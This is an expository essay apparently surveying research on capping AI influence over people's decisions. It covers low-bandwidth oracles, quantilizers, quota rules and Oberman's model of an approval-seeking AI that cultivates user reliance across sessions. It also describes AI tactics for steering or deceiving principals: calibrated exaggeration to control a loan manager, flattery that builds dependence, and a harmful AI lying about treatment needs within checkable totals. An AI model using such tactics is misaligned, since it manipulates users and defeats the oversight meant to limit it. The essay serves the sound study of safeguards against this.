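Experiments can establish causes, but they leave out much of what people use AI for. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. An automated, privacy-preserving tool rated each conversation for three risks: that it could distort the user's view of reality, that the user was handing moral judgements to the AI, and that the user was handing it personal decisions or actions that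 depend on their values.

The most common severe risk, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. If the rate were close to one in a thousand, a service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of severe cases daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risks were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

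Some of the conversations closely resemble the loss of real authority that worries safety researchers. Users repeatedly asked the AI what to write to a romantic partner and received complete messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. They appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. Some later regretted it and said of a message, "it wasn't me".

Most of the ratings, though, describe what a conversation could do. A transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards, let alone what they would have done without the AI. Someone who asks for a script may already have wanted to say exactly that, and a user who believes in a conspiracy may have believed in it for years before the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that severe risks were more common among vulnerable users, but this doesn't show whether the AI made their situation worse or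 they turned to it because things were already bad.

The trend over time has the same problem. Among conversations that users chose to send as feedback, the share with moderate or severe risks appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but different people may also have been sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any model.

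Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Training models on such ratings may reward them for taking over decisions. The ratings could also mean many people like to hand over some of their decisions.

### Reasons for doubt

Even if all these results hold, AI may not be a powerful persuader of individuals. The fund investors had little to go on besides the advice, and people who can't tell which fund is better are easy to sway. Sabour and colleagues' participants made hypothetical choices, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had at most £1 to give away. Psychologists who study older techniques, such as asking for a small favour before a large one, have mostly found small effects. A shift in attitudes of 13 points during a chat but 2 points ten months later is consistent with those findings.

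The settings also favoured the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they paid participants for their time, and that a campaign would struggle to get members of the public to talk for 14 minutes, the median length of the conversations. Their human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a family doctor might well have been more persuasive than the AI.

These objections are good reasons not to claim that an AI can talk anyone into anything. They are weaker evidence that an AI can't change important decisions, because the most informative experiments would be unethical. Nobody has randomly assigned people to an AI that promotes the wrong operation or a ruinous mortgage. Akbulut and colleagues note that they could not defend causing real harm to participants, and Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health problems might have made them vulnerable.

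The strongest evidence is that a single conversation with an AI can moderately shift people's positions on questions where they have no firm view. For larger decisions, months of use seems a more plausible danger than one brilliant argument, but experiments lasting weeks have so far mostly reported people's feelings and intentions rather than their actual decisions.

### Where a cap might go

In the fund experiment, a 10-point cap on influence, measured against no advice, would have blocked both the chatbot that led investors to the better fund and the one that led them away from it. A 25-point cap would have allowed the good advice and blocked the bad, but only because the bad advice happened to have the larger effect.

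A human in the same role may be a more useful reference, as Kanwal and Tran suggest for tutors. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders moved attitudes by about 5 to 10 points, and the AI exceeded them by 4 to 8. A developer could try to bring the AI down to the human range, for example with the limits on length and speed, but those would also remove true and useful information. A human amount of influence also isn't clearly safe for an AI. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, while a popular chatbot can hold far more in a day and push in the same direction every time.

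Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that capping an AI's behaviour without measuring how people respond is risky. Halving the warmth of the friendliest version, from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5, would have made users more attached to it.

The right cap also depends on when the effect is measured. A limit of 10 points per conversation would have blocked the average political chat with an AI, although less than 2 points of its effect remained months later. The same limit could be far too loose for a person who talks to the AI every day, if each conversation renews or adds to the effect of the last. Hackenburg and colleagues say that possibility still needs to be tested.

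## How can a single answer or task be capped?

A developer who sets a limit of 10 points per conversation still has to build a system that keeps to it. Researchers have proposed several designs for a single answer or task, which restrict either what the AI may send or what the principal does with it.

### Fewer possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, an AI that can only choose its answer from a list. If the list has k answers, the one it chooses can carry at most log₂ k bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and an answer from a list of 1,024 carries at most 10. To build the list, the designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, such as one that persuades a supervisor to release the AI, and allow only shorter messages.

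Capping the length of an answer limits how many different outcomes the AI can choose between. If it may only say "A" or "B", it can't talk a manager into giving it access to the firm's bank account. But that one bit is still enough to decide which of the two options a fully trusting manager picks, and a longer message could not give the AI any more influence over that choice.

An adviser can have even finer control with a single number. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) gives the example of a loan manager who underestimates high probabilities. When an algorithm reports an 80% chance that an applicant will repay, the manager acts as if the chance were 67%. An algorithm that has learned this habit can report 94% instead, and the manager then acts as if the chance were 80%.

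Xu and Dean say an algorithm has "full control" if, for every applicant, some recommendation produces the decision it is aiming for. The algorithm would lose that control over a manager who never went above 70% for a certain kind of applicant. In their model, the algorithm can learn the manager's habits while giving only truthful recommendations. It mainly needs to see how the manager responds to different recommendations for applicants who look the same to the manager. Real managers would be harder to control, because the model assumes managers know nothing the algorithm doesn't and always respond in the same way.

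Limiting the algorithm to a short list of answers would weaken this kind of control. If it could report only 20%, 50% or 80%, the manager would act on 33%, 50% or 67%, so the algorithm could no longer bring the manager's estimate to exactly 80%. It could still double that estimate, from 33% to 67%, by reporting 80% instead of 20%.

The manager's own suspicion can have a similar effect. When Xu and Dean let the manager anticipate the algorithm's exaggeration and correct for it, the algorithm revealed only a range that contained its preferred decision. The manager becomes harder to steer but gets less information.

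Armstrong and O'Rourke warn most strongly against questions whose answers can make themselves true. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push up its price. The oracle would then be choosing the winner instead of predicting it. "Which supplier will we sign with?" has the same problem, which can be avoided by asking instead which supplier delivered late more often last year.

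Splitting a long answer among several oracles can defeat the limit. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can check the first half before asking for the second, this is safe. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message.

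### Limiting the shift itself

A more direct approach is to cap the shift in the decision. Under the 10-point limit, for example, the manager's chance of choosing A can rise from 60% to at most 70%.

A developer could meet this cap by sending the message that raises A to 85% to only 40 managers in every 100, picked at random. On average,

0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% = 70%.

The average is now within the cap, but each manager who reads the message still moves by 25 points. The cap has limited the AI's influence on the group as a whole without reducing its influence on anyone who received its advice.

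Random withholding also blocks good advice as often as bad advice. It prevents 15 of the 25 changed decisions that the message would have caused, whether those changes are mistakes or improvements. Withholding does more harm when the message is that B's factory has burned down. That news would raise the share of managers choosing A from 60% to 100%, so the cap would let only 25 in 100 hear it. Of the other 75, 30 would still sign with B.

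Sending a message in only 40% of cases keeps 40% of its expected benefit or harm. If the advice does more good than harm on average, the cap loses most of the benefit, and if the advice does more harm than good, the developer should send nothing. A partial cap therefore makes sense mainly for someone who wants to limit worst-case damage, even if the average outcome is worse.

The developer could instead weaken the message until it moves each manager by only 10 points. That would require predicting how each manager will react, and nobody can check such a prediction for an individual. The weaker message could also be misleading. For example, "B may face some delays" might keep the shift within 10 points, but it would understate a fire that destroyed the factory.

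Some researchers limit an AI's effects more broadly. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an AI five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The AI can't justify a larger impact by doing its task better. It also shouldn't lie about the fire to reduce its influence, because truthfulness ranks above low impact. But the impact measure builds on earlier work about how an action changes what an AI could achieve, so it doesn't cap how far the AI moves a manager's decision.

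### Staying close to ordinary answers

Another option is to let the AI look for good answers but keep it close to the answers people would ordinarily give. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) presents one such design, the *quantilizer*, by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the answers human advisers would give, weighted by how often they would give each one. It ranks these answers by how well it expects them to achieve its goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

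With q = 1, the AI simply imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring answer that the distribution contains. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer chooses any answer at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does:

probability under the quantilizer ≤ probability under the base distribution ÷ q.

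It follows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, as long as harm can't be negative.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ordinary answers, and two of them contain a plausible mistake that would cost the manager's firm £50,000. The table shows the worst case, in which both are among the highest-scoring answers.

| How the AI picks | Chance of a costly answer | Expected cost |
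|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.2% | £100 |
| At random from the top 100 (q = 0.1) | 2% | £1,000 |
| At random from the top 10 (q = 0.01) | 20% | £10,000 |
| Always the highest-scoring answer | 100% | £50,000 |

The bound holds even if nobody can tell which answers are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it.

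The guarantee is much weaker as a limit on influence. By the same reasoning, a quantilizer can shift decisions from the base distribution by a total variation distance of up to 1 − q, or 0.9 when q = 0.1. Suppose that after ordinary answers, 80% of managers choose A and 20% choose B. If a tenth of those answers would persuade every manager to choose B, and the AI scores them highest, a 0.1-quantilizer raises the share choosing B from 20% to 100%. To guarantee a shift of no more than 10 points, the developer would have to set q to at least 0.9, so the AI could discard only the lowest-scoring tenth of ordinary answers.

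The quantilizer is better at limiting unusual outcomes. If ordinary answers lead one manager in 1,000 to choose an obscure third supplier, a 0.1-quantilizer can raise that to at most one in 100.

All of this depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and there is no obvious source for an AI adviser. Human advisers have biases and commercial interests, and an earlier AI model's answers have the same weakness here as when they are used as a baseline.

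The bound on harm also requires a limit on an answer's hidden benefits. Suppose half of the ordinary answers cost the firm £100 in ways that the AI's score doesn't include, and the other half gain it £100 in such ways. The average hidden harm is zero, so the bound, which is that average multiplied by 1/q, is also zero. But if the harmful half score higher, a 0.5-quantilizer sends only those answers and costs the firm £100 every time. Carey shows that with no limit on hidden benefits, the quantilizer has no performance guarantee.

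Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, giving the AI a flawed score in each. In one game, the real aim was to move forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward. An AI that fully optimised the score learned to lean and fall over. In all three games, quantilizers trained on human play did better at the real aim than the full optimisers. But they did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players in only one game and somewhat worse in the other two, so the experiments give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation.

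In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one contributor called training a quantilizer an open problem. For single answers, a developer could approximate one without special training by drawing ten answers from an ordinary model and sending the best. No answer could then be more than ten times as likely as it would be in a single draw.

One critic argued that a quantilizer is little more than a low-bandwidth AI, because it performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that can send roughly log₂(1/q) bits, or 3.3 bits for q = 0.1. The argument assumes that the AI chooses among all possible strategies, including computer programs, so it applies less clearly when the base distribution consists of ordinary human answers.

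Capping an AI also reduces its performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers designs that make an AI optimise less strongly, but argues that they are unlikely to be worthwhile because they limit its planning on every task. This objection seems stronger for an AI running a long project than for one writing a single comparison of suppliers, where the manager may need only an ordinary good answer.

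### Fixing the totals in advance

The principal can also limit the AI's influence by committing to a rule before hearing any advice. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) studies *quota rules*, which fix how often the principal will take each action whatever the adviser reports. In one example, a chief executive decides to dismiss 10% of a division's staff. The division's manager designs the evaluations, which determine who leaves but not how many. A manager who wants a large division can't save jobs by rating everyone highly, so the best remaining option is to evaluate people in the way that helps the firm most.

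The model assumes that the adviser cares about the principal's goal but also has a preference for certain actions. Under a quota, the adviser's total gain from this preference is

Σ q(a) × b(a),

where q(a) is the fixed share of decisions in which the principal takes action a, and b(a) is the adviser's extra gain from that action. The adviser's report can't change either number. To do better, the adviser has to help the principal make better decisions within the quota.

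Suppose a firm has 100 contracts to award. Supplier A is right for 60 of them and B for 40, but only the AI can find out which are which. The AI prefers good decisions, but it also strongly prefers A. If the managers always choose the supplier that looks best, the AI does best by revealing nothing. A then has a 60% chance of being right for each contract, so the managers give A all 100 and get 60 right. If the firm instead commits to giving A exactly 60 contracts, the AI gains nothing by withholding the evidence. It reveals the evidence, and the managers get all 100 right.

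The quota costs the firm something if the AI turns out to have no useful evidence. The managers then have to award 60 contracts to A and 40 to B blindly, and get on average

60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 52

right, compared with 60 if they had been free to give everything to A. Bergemann and colleagues call this kind of cost *decision loss*. They call the harm from an adviser's choosing worse evidence for its own reasons *agency loss*.

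If strong evidence can change the totals even a little, a biased adviser has a reason to choose whatever evidence shifts them its way. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if the principal knows neither the adviser's bias nor what evidence it can provide, no rule does better in the worst case than the best quota. A firm with good grounds to trust its AI might still do better on average without a quota.

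If the principal does know these things, a threat works just as well. The principal can threaten to take the action the adviser likes least unless the adviser provides the best available evidence. But a principal who overestimates what evidence exists will punish an adviser that is doing its best.

Quota rules assume that the adviser's preferences don't depend on the facts. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this could be true of an AI rewarded in training for its style of output. It would not be true of an AI that preferred the firm to choose A precisely when A was worse. A quota is still the best rule against such an adviser, but it has to be set for the least evidence the adviser could provide. If the adviser might provide none, the firm in the example should ignore the AI and give all 100 contracts to A.

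The model also assumes that the adviser commits to a method of gathering evidence and can't lie about the results, but a language model can make things up. Quotas are also hard to apply to one-off decisions. A manager with a single contract can't give 60% of it to A, and would have to fix A's and B's chances in advance and perhaps draw lots. Few managers would accept a rule that could make them choose B after learning that B can't deliver.

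### Limiting which cases the AI can affect

A principal who has reliable data can use it to limit the damage from an AI that lies. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a risky medical treatment, where treating a patient gains 1 point if the patient needs it and loses 1 point if not. The system's designer doesn't know whether the AI's objective is to help or to do as much harm as possible.

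Suppose past records show that 30 patients in 100 need the treatment, but not which ones. The designer gives the AI another attribute of the patients, such as their pattern of irregular heartbeats, and the AI reports how many patients with and without that attribute need treatment. The designer treats a group if, according to the report, at least half of its members need treatment. The AI can lie, but the designer will notice if its figures don't add up to 30.

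If the designer will accept at most 10 wrong treatments, the attribute should single out only 10 patients. A helpful AI can then get up to 10 patients treated who need it, while a harmful one can cause up to 10 wrong treatments. Neither AI can get the other 90 patients treated, because it would have to claim that at least 45 of them need treatment, and the records show that only 30 of all 100 patients do.

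This argument can fail when a third or more of the patients need treatment. Suppose 40 in 100 need it, and an attribute singles out exactly those 40. A harmful AI can report that none of the 40 need treatment and that 40 of the other 60 do. The total is correct, so the designer doesn't notice the false report and treats all 60, none of whom need it. This loses 60 points, even though the attribute singled out only 40 patients.

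The cap works again when the group is smaller. If the attribute singles out fewer than 20 patients, more than 80 remain, and the AI would have to claim that more than 40 of those need treatment. When 40 of every 100 patients need treatment, the best and worst results per 100 are as follows.

| Patients the attribute singles out | Helpful AI | Harmful AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20 | About +20 | About −20 |
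| 40 | +40 | −60 |

The best row depends on how likely the AI is to be harmful. If the designer weights the results by that probability, singling out 40 patients is best when the probability is below one third, the middle option is best between one third and one half, and singling out nobody is best above one half.

When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the designer should generally use the AI either fully or not at all, because each extra patient the AI can affect adds 1 point to the best case and takes 1 point from the worst. As with the messages sent to 40% of managers, a partial cap here mainly suits someone who insists on a limit to the possible loss.

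Fudenberg and Liang's method limits how many patients the AI can affect, but the AI may completely determine what happens to each patient it does affect. The method also depends on records that the AI can't alter. Hospitals may have such records for an established treatment, but a manager choosing between two new suppliers would have no comparable records.

### An influence budget for each instruction

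All of these designs work poorly for requests that ought to change the principal's mind, such as a philosophy lesson. A commenter on Harms's 2024 post on corrigibility suggested that the AI should work out how much influence each instruction calls for and use no more than that. This would set a separate limit for each instruction, whereas Kanwal and Tran's influence budget covers a period of use.

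The AI would compare simple ways of carrying out the instruction and avoid those with an unusually large effect on the principal's values. Suppose most ordinary philosophy lessons change how strongly students hold some of their values by 3 to 9 points on a 100-point scale. A lesson that changes them by 30 points would exceed the budget. The reader also wanted the AI to avoid a lesson carefully designed to change nothing, because that would be unusual too. If the AI expected to have much more or less influence than the principal would want, it should ask first. The reader wanted to leave the AI free to protect the principal's safety and communications.

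Harms thought something like this might work, but he raised an objection. A propagandist could offer resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. An AI asked for a philosophy lesson could then use its allowed influence to promote those values and collect the resources. The student's values might change no more than in an ordinary lesson, so a limit on the amount of change alone would not prevent this.

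The reader answered that the AI's method of influence, like the amount, should be ordinary for the task. A philosophy teacher ordinarily explains arguments and answers questions, but does not sell part of the lesson to an outside group. The amended rule keeps the dose limit and also restricts how the AI may influence someone, which would exclude the propagandist.

Another comment in the discussion suggested that the AI shouldn't necessarily turn down such an offer on the principal's behalf. A health insurer might pay for a campaign to help someone stop smoking, and that person might gladly accept both the help and the money. The AI could explain the likely benefits and harms and let the principal decide, although the AI would still be the one describing the offer.

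The discussion left unclear how to measure an ordinary amount or manner of influence, and a slant shared by most AI systems would again pass as ordinary. An AI that judged its own lessons could also be wrong about what is typical, or have reasons to describe an unusual lesson as normal.

No experiment has settled whether an AI could learn to follow such a rule. Harms told Wilbin in an October 2025 interview that there had been essentially no empirical work on even his broader framework for corrigibility.

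## Does a cap still hold over a long relationship?

An AI can stay within its limit on every answer while its influence keeps growing, because a person may follow the hundredth answer far more readily than the first. In an August 2026 paper on the advice channel, Adam Oberman analyzes this growth mathematically to find out which safeguards still guarantee anything after months of use. The paper appears to have no published replies yet.

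### How reliance builds up

Oberman models the relationship as a series of rounds. In each round, the AI sends a message, and the person either follows it, with probability ε, or does what they would have done anyway, with probability 1 − ε. The AI's influence on one decision is ε multiplied by the distance between the two courses of action, so it can't exceed ε. In the supplier example, where 60% of managers would choose A anyway, a reliance of ε = 0.625 gives an influence of 0.625 × 0.40 = 0.25.

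Reliance changes from round to round according to

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t)).

Here t is the round number, and ε(t) is reliance in that round. δ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades before the next round. η is how strongly the current message builds reliance, which is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering or engaging one. The factor 1 − ε(t) is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so reliance grows more slowly as that share shrinks.

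Suppose reliance starts at zero and never fades, and every message has η = 0.01. Reliance is 1% after one message, 1.99% after two and about 50% after 69. If a fraction δ = 0.01 of it also fades each round, reliance levels off at η/(η + δ), or 50%.

A message can build reliance without changing any decision. If the manager already plans to choose A and the AI warmly praises the plan, the choice stays the same, so a monitor that checks only for changed decisions detects nothing. But the manager may be more willing to follow the AI next time.

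### When building reliance pays

Oberman assumes that the AI seeks approval, such as a good rating from the user in each round. It can either *answer*, which earns the most approval now and builds no reliance, or *cultivate*, by sending a slightly less useful message that makes the user more dependent. Cultivating lowers approval by c in the current round but raises it later, because a user who relies on the AI second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher. The approval from reliance is α × ε, where α measures the strength of that effect.

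The AI's patience also matters. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much the AI values approval in the next round compared with approval now. At γ = 0.95, approval one round later counts for 95% as much, and approval two rounds later for about 90%. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which in this case equals 20 rounds of approval at full weight.

One cultivating message raises the next round's reliance by η(1 − ε) and its approval by αη(1 − ε). The increase then shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ each round as reliance fades, and by γ as the AI discounts the future. Adding up all later rounds gives a total gain of

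γαη(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

Cultivating pays if this is more than c. The gain is largest when ε = 0, so if it doesn't pay then, it never does. Setting ε to 0 and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

γ* = c ÷ (αη + c(1 − δ)).

In Oberman's main example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, which gives a threshold of 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An AI with γ = 0.9 always answers. An AI with γ = 0.95 gives up 0.10 by sending its first cultivating message and eventually gains 0.19. Each further message gains less, because less behaviour is left to win over, and cultivation no longer produces a net gain once reliance reaches about 47%. The formulas give the following results for other levels of patience.

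| γ | Gain from the first cultivating message (cost 0.10) | Rounds of cultivation | Reliance when cultivation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 229 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 459 | 99% |

Apart from its patience, the AI's preferences are the same in every row. Oberman concludes that a safety test of the AI's disposition isn't enough, because the same AI could be harmless in short sessions but cultivate reliance when deployed as an assistant with a long memory.

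Forgetting makes a large difference too. If 5% of reliance faded each round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, so the AI with γ = 0.95 would never cultivate.

### Why a check at launch guarantees so little

Suppose a developer measures reliance, ε, before launch, finds that it is zero, and certifies the AI as safe on that basis. The developer also checks that no message has more influence than the current ε allows. Oberman calls this *static boxing*, and his first result is that every message passes the check, because influence on a single decision can't exceed the current ε and the limit rises whenever ε does.

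The certified figure goes out of date. With γ = 0.95, reliance rises from 0 to 47% in 64 rounds, even though every message passes the check.

Oberman measures the person's loss by what they can still *guarantee*, meaning the value they can secure by their own plan whatever the AI sends. In his smallest example, someone chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the hard task. If the AI recommends the easy one, they choose it with probability ε, so they can guarantee only 1 − ε per round. Their guarantee is just as low if the AI always recommends the hard task and they do well, because they would still follow it with probability ε if its advice changed.

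In this example, a sufficiently patient AI can push the loss above any level short of 100%. A bound that depends only on the reliance measured at launch therefore can't rule out an almost total loss.

Reliance never grows below the patience threshold, so not every AI ends up controlling its user. A developer who knew α, c, η, δ and γ could calculate how far reliance would grow and certify that figure instead of the original, but nobody has measured these quantities for a real assistant. A different safeguard would hold reliance down by checking it repeatedly against the original figure and stopping the AI whenever reliance exceeds that figure.

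### What an enforced cap guarantees

Oberman's *exogenous cap* is a limit that keeps reliance at or below a fixed level in every round. If the manager could raise the cap by clicking "allow", the AI could persuade the manager to do so, and the cap would no longer be exogenous.

If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, the cap limits the total value of the guarantee they lose to

cap ÷ (1 − γ)².

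Here γ also discounts the person's own future. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the AI gets a new chance to steer the person in every round, and the other because a single bad turn may affect every later round.

Small shifts can therefore add up to a large loss. In a technical supplement, Oberman takes γ = 0.9 and lets the AI redirect 5% of the probability at each step. The formula then gives a loss of up to 0.05/0.01 = 5, which is half the maximum total value of 10.

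This figure is an upper limit, and the loss in the supplement's example of lasting harm is smaller. In that example, a person earns 1 per round until the AI steers them into a situation worth 0 that they can't leave. With a 5% chance of this in each round, their expected total is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, which is about 3.1 less than the 10 they would expect without steering.

The next table applies the same calculations to an AI that always pushes the wrong way, with γ = 0.95. The loss is a share of the most the person could have earned.

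| Cap on reliance | Loss if a bad choice affects one round | Loss if a bad choice is permanent | Oberman's general limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 16% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 49% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 83% | None below 100% |

A 25% cap could be reasonable for an AI that helps choose lunch, where a poor choice affects only one afternoon, but it would give little protection to someone deciding whether to sign away a house. The general limit is useful only when the cap is below 1 − γ, so a longer horizon requires a stricter cap.

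The cap also doesn't remove the AI's motive to cultivate reliance. In the main example with γ = 0.95, an AI under a 25% cap would still gain by doing so until it reached the cap, after about 29 messages. The cap then stops reliance from rising further towards 47%.

Oberman doesn't explain how to enforce a cap, which may be the largest practical gap in the proposal. Nobody can measure ε directly, because it depends on what the person would have done without the message. One crude method is to withhold the AI at random, as with a cap on a single answer. If managers can use it for only 25 of every 100 contracts, they can get its advice on at most 25. But they would again lose good advice along with bad, and they might still apply last week's advice to today's contract. Oberman adds that the people who run an institution's cap may use AI themselves, so the cap might not stay independent of AI's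 influence.

### What a memory reset guarantees

A periodic reset instead targets the AI's motive for cultivating reliance. Every τ rounds, it returns the principal's reliance to its starting level. To cultivate reliance, the AI has to give something up now in order to gain more later. If the reset comes early enough, the AI doesn't have time to gain back what it gave up.

With γ = 0.95 in the main example, a cultivating message in the first round of a 15-round session raises approval over the next 14 rounds by a total of about 0.097, less than the 0.10 lost by sending it. In a 16-round session the gain is about 0.102, so the AI cultivates in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

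The extra round makes little difference. In a 16-round session, only the first cultivating message is worth sending, and reliance reaches just 1% before the reset. In a 50-round session, 27 are worth sending, and reliance reaches about 24%. In this example, a developer who slightly misjudged the safe length would therefore do little harm, but one who misjudged it badly could do a lot.

A reset doesn't limit reliance within a session. Someone who arrives already trusting the AI can follow its advice from the first message, and an unusually persuasive AI could build strong reliance in a few rounds. The reset also removes only the motive that comes from approval. If the AI or the company running it has another reason to get the manager to sign with supplier A, one session may be enough.

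A more basic problem is that a developer can erase an AI's memory but not the user's habit of relying on the AI. In the five-day trial in *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships every day. Their readiness to take its advice rose slightly from session to session, and the rise was at least as clear when the AI had no memory of previous days as when it had one. The trial had no group without an AI and the topic changed daily, so the rise may have other causes, but it suggests that a memory wipe can leave reliance intact.

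In the main example, if even 6% of the reliance survived each wipe, cultivating it would become worthwhile again in 15-round sessions, because some of the benefit would carry over into later ones. Sessions of 10 rounds would be safer, since nearly half of the reliance would have to survive before cultivating it became worthwhile.

Wiping the AI's memory might still help by changing how the AI behaves. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often became more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they want to hear, when given a record of earlier interaction. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems that carry information between sessions may have the same effect. In Oberman's terms, a wipe might make the AI's messages build less reliance (a lower η), even if it doesn't remove existing reliance.

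### Neither safeguard undoes past steering

Suppose a manager could sign a ten-year exclusive contract with a poor supplier each month, and the AI recommends it every time. A cap holds reliance at 5%, so the manager has a 5% chance of signing each month. Among a hundred such managers, about 51 will have signed after 14 months and about 95 after five years, even though reliance never exceeded the cap. Lowering reliance to zero afterwards would not release them from the contracts.

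Resets have the same weakness. Suppose the AI starts each session with no reliance and, in every round, both recommends the contract and builds reliance at η = 0.01. In a session of 15 rounds, reliance never rises above about 13%. But the manager gets through the whole session without signing only if they resist in every round, and the probability of that is

0.99⁰ × 0.99¹ × 0.99² × … × 0.99¹⁴ = 0.99¹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.35.

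The manager therefore has about a 65% chance of signing before the first reset.

Oberman calls this part of the loss *displacement*, meaning that the AI has already moved the person into a worse situation. The cap limits only the other part, the person's weakened ability to secure a good outcome from where they now are. Displacement looks larger or smaller depending on when it is measured. From the day of launch, a contract signed in five years counts for little, because γ discounts the distant future. Five years later, nearly all the managers are locked in, and all their losses from then on count in full. This is his reason for installing caps and resets at launch, though he leaves open how to limit displacement itself.

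### How reliance grows in practice

The model's growth equation does not depend on the quality of the advice. Oberman chose this so that his guarantees would hold for good and bad advice alike, but it makes the equation a doubtful description of people.

The closest test so far is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), in which students discussed five reasoning questions in turn with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. In the fifth it argued against the student's answer. The table shows how often students adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation, which in these two experiments was about a question they felt unsure of.

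| The AI's first four answers | Students learned the correct answer each time | Students never learned it |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the AI's persuasiveness started high and did not change consistently over the conversations. With feedback, it rose for the accurate AI and fell for the others. A third experiment, with 420 students, ended with a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. When students received feedback, an AI that had always been right talked 67% of them out of the correct answer, and one that had always been wrong talked 21% out of it. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

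These results fit Oberman's equation poorly. He assumes reliance starts low and the AI's messages build it up. In the experiments, reliance was high from the start and changed mainly when students found out whether the AI had been right. If people begin at a reliance of, say, 50%, the AI in the main example with γ = 0.95 has no reason to cultivate, because cultivation stops benefiting it once reliance reaches 47%. A check at launch would also be more useful than the theorem suggests, because most of the reliance would already be present.

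But five conversations in one sitting, each lasting little more than a minute in the first experiment, can't show what happens over a year. The researchers also told the AI to win each argument, not to make students dependent on it. And learning from mistakes requires feedback that people often lack. A manager may not find out for months that a supplier delivers late, and may never find out how the rejected supplier would have done.

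People can learn a lot when they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants got better over repeated trials at correcting for an AI's misleading confidence, even when higher confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right.

Longer studies have mixed results. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up a 2024 experiment in which some participants used AI for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. They grew more attached to it, but their self-reported dependency did not measurably increase. The group that used AI and the internet as usual had only 60 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an early and lasting shift towards a flattering AI, quite unlike the slow climb over 64 rounds. This shift fits Oberman's equation if η and δ are both large, so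 that reliance rises quickly and soon levels off.

Nobody has fitted the equation to data of this kind, and it isn't obvious how to. In the model, reliance is a share of behaviour, but most of these studies asked people how they felt or what they would do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that recent reviews find no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. Oberman calls the equation a caricature, because one number can't describe someone who trusts an AI about grammar but not about money.

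### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out people who learn from a message without following it, such as a driver who guesses from an odd detour that traffic is heavy ahead and picks a third route. Oberman's supplement shows that such a person can guarantee at least as much as the person in the model, so his formulas may overstate the loss. The two lose the same amount when reliance is 0 or 1. It is not known whether the loss of the person who learns from messages grows steadily with reliance between those values.

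Another assumption is that the AI can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. If it can't, more reliance can make the AI less powerful. For example, an AI that could only recommend B but earned approval when the person chose A would earn less approval as the person relied on it more. The assumption seems reasonable for an AI adviser because a chatbot can write almost any recommendation.

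The assumption that cultivating lowers approval is more doubtful. If c is zero, the patience threshold is also zero, and cultivating benefits any AI that cares at all about the next round. Flattery may well please people immediately. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it was the tactic most strongly associated with success in persuading people, and users of Claude gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked taking over their decisions. If users also like the dependence-building message best, training that rewards approval could favour it without any planning by the AI, and shorter sessions wouldn't remove the motive.

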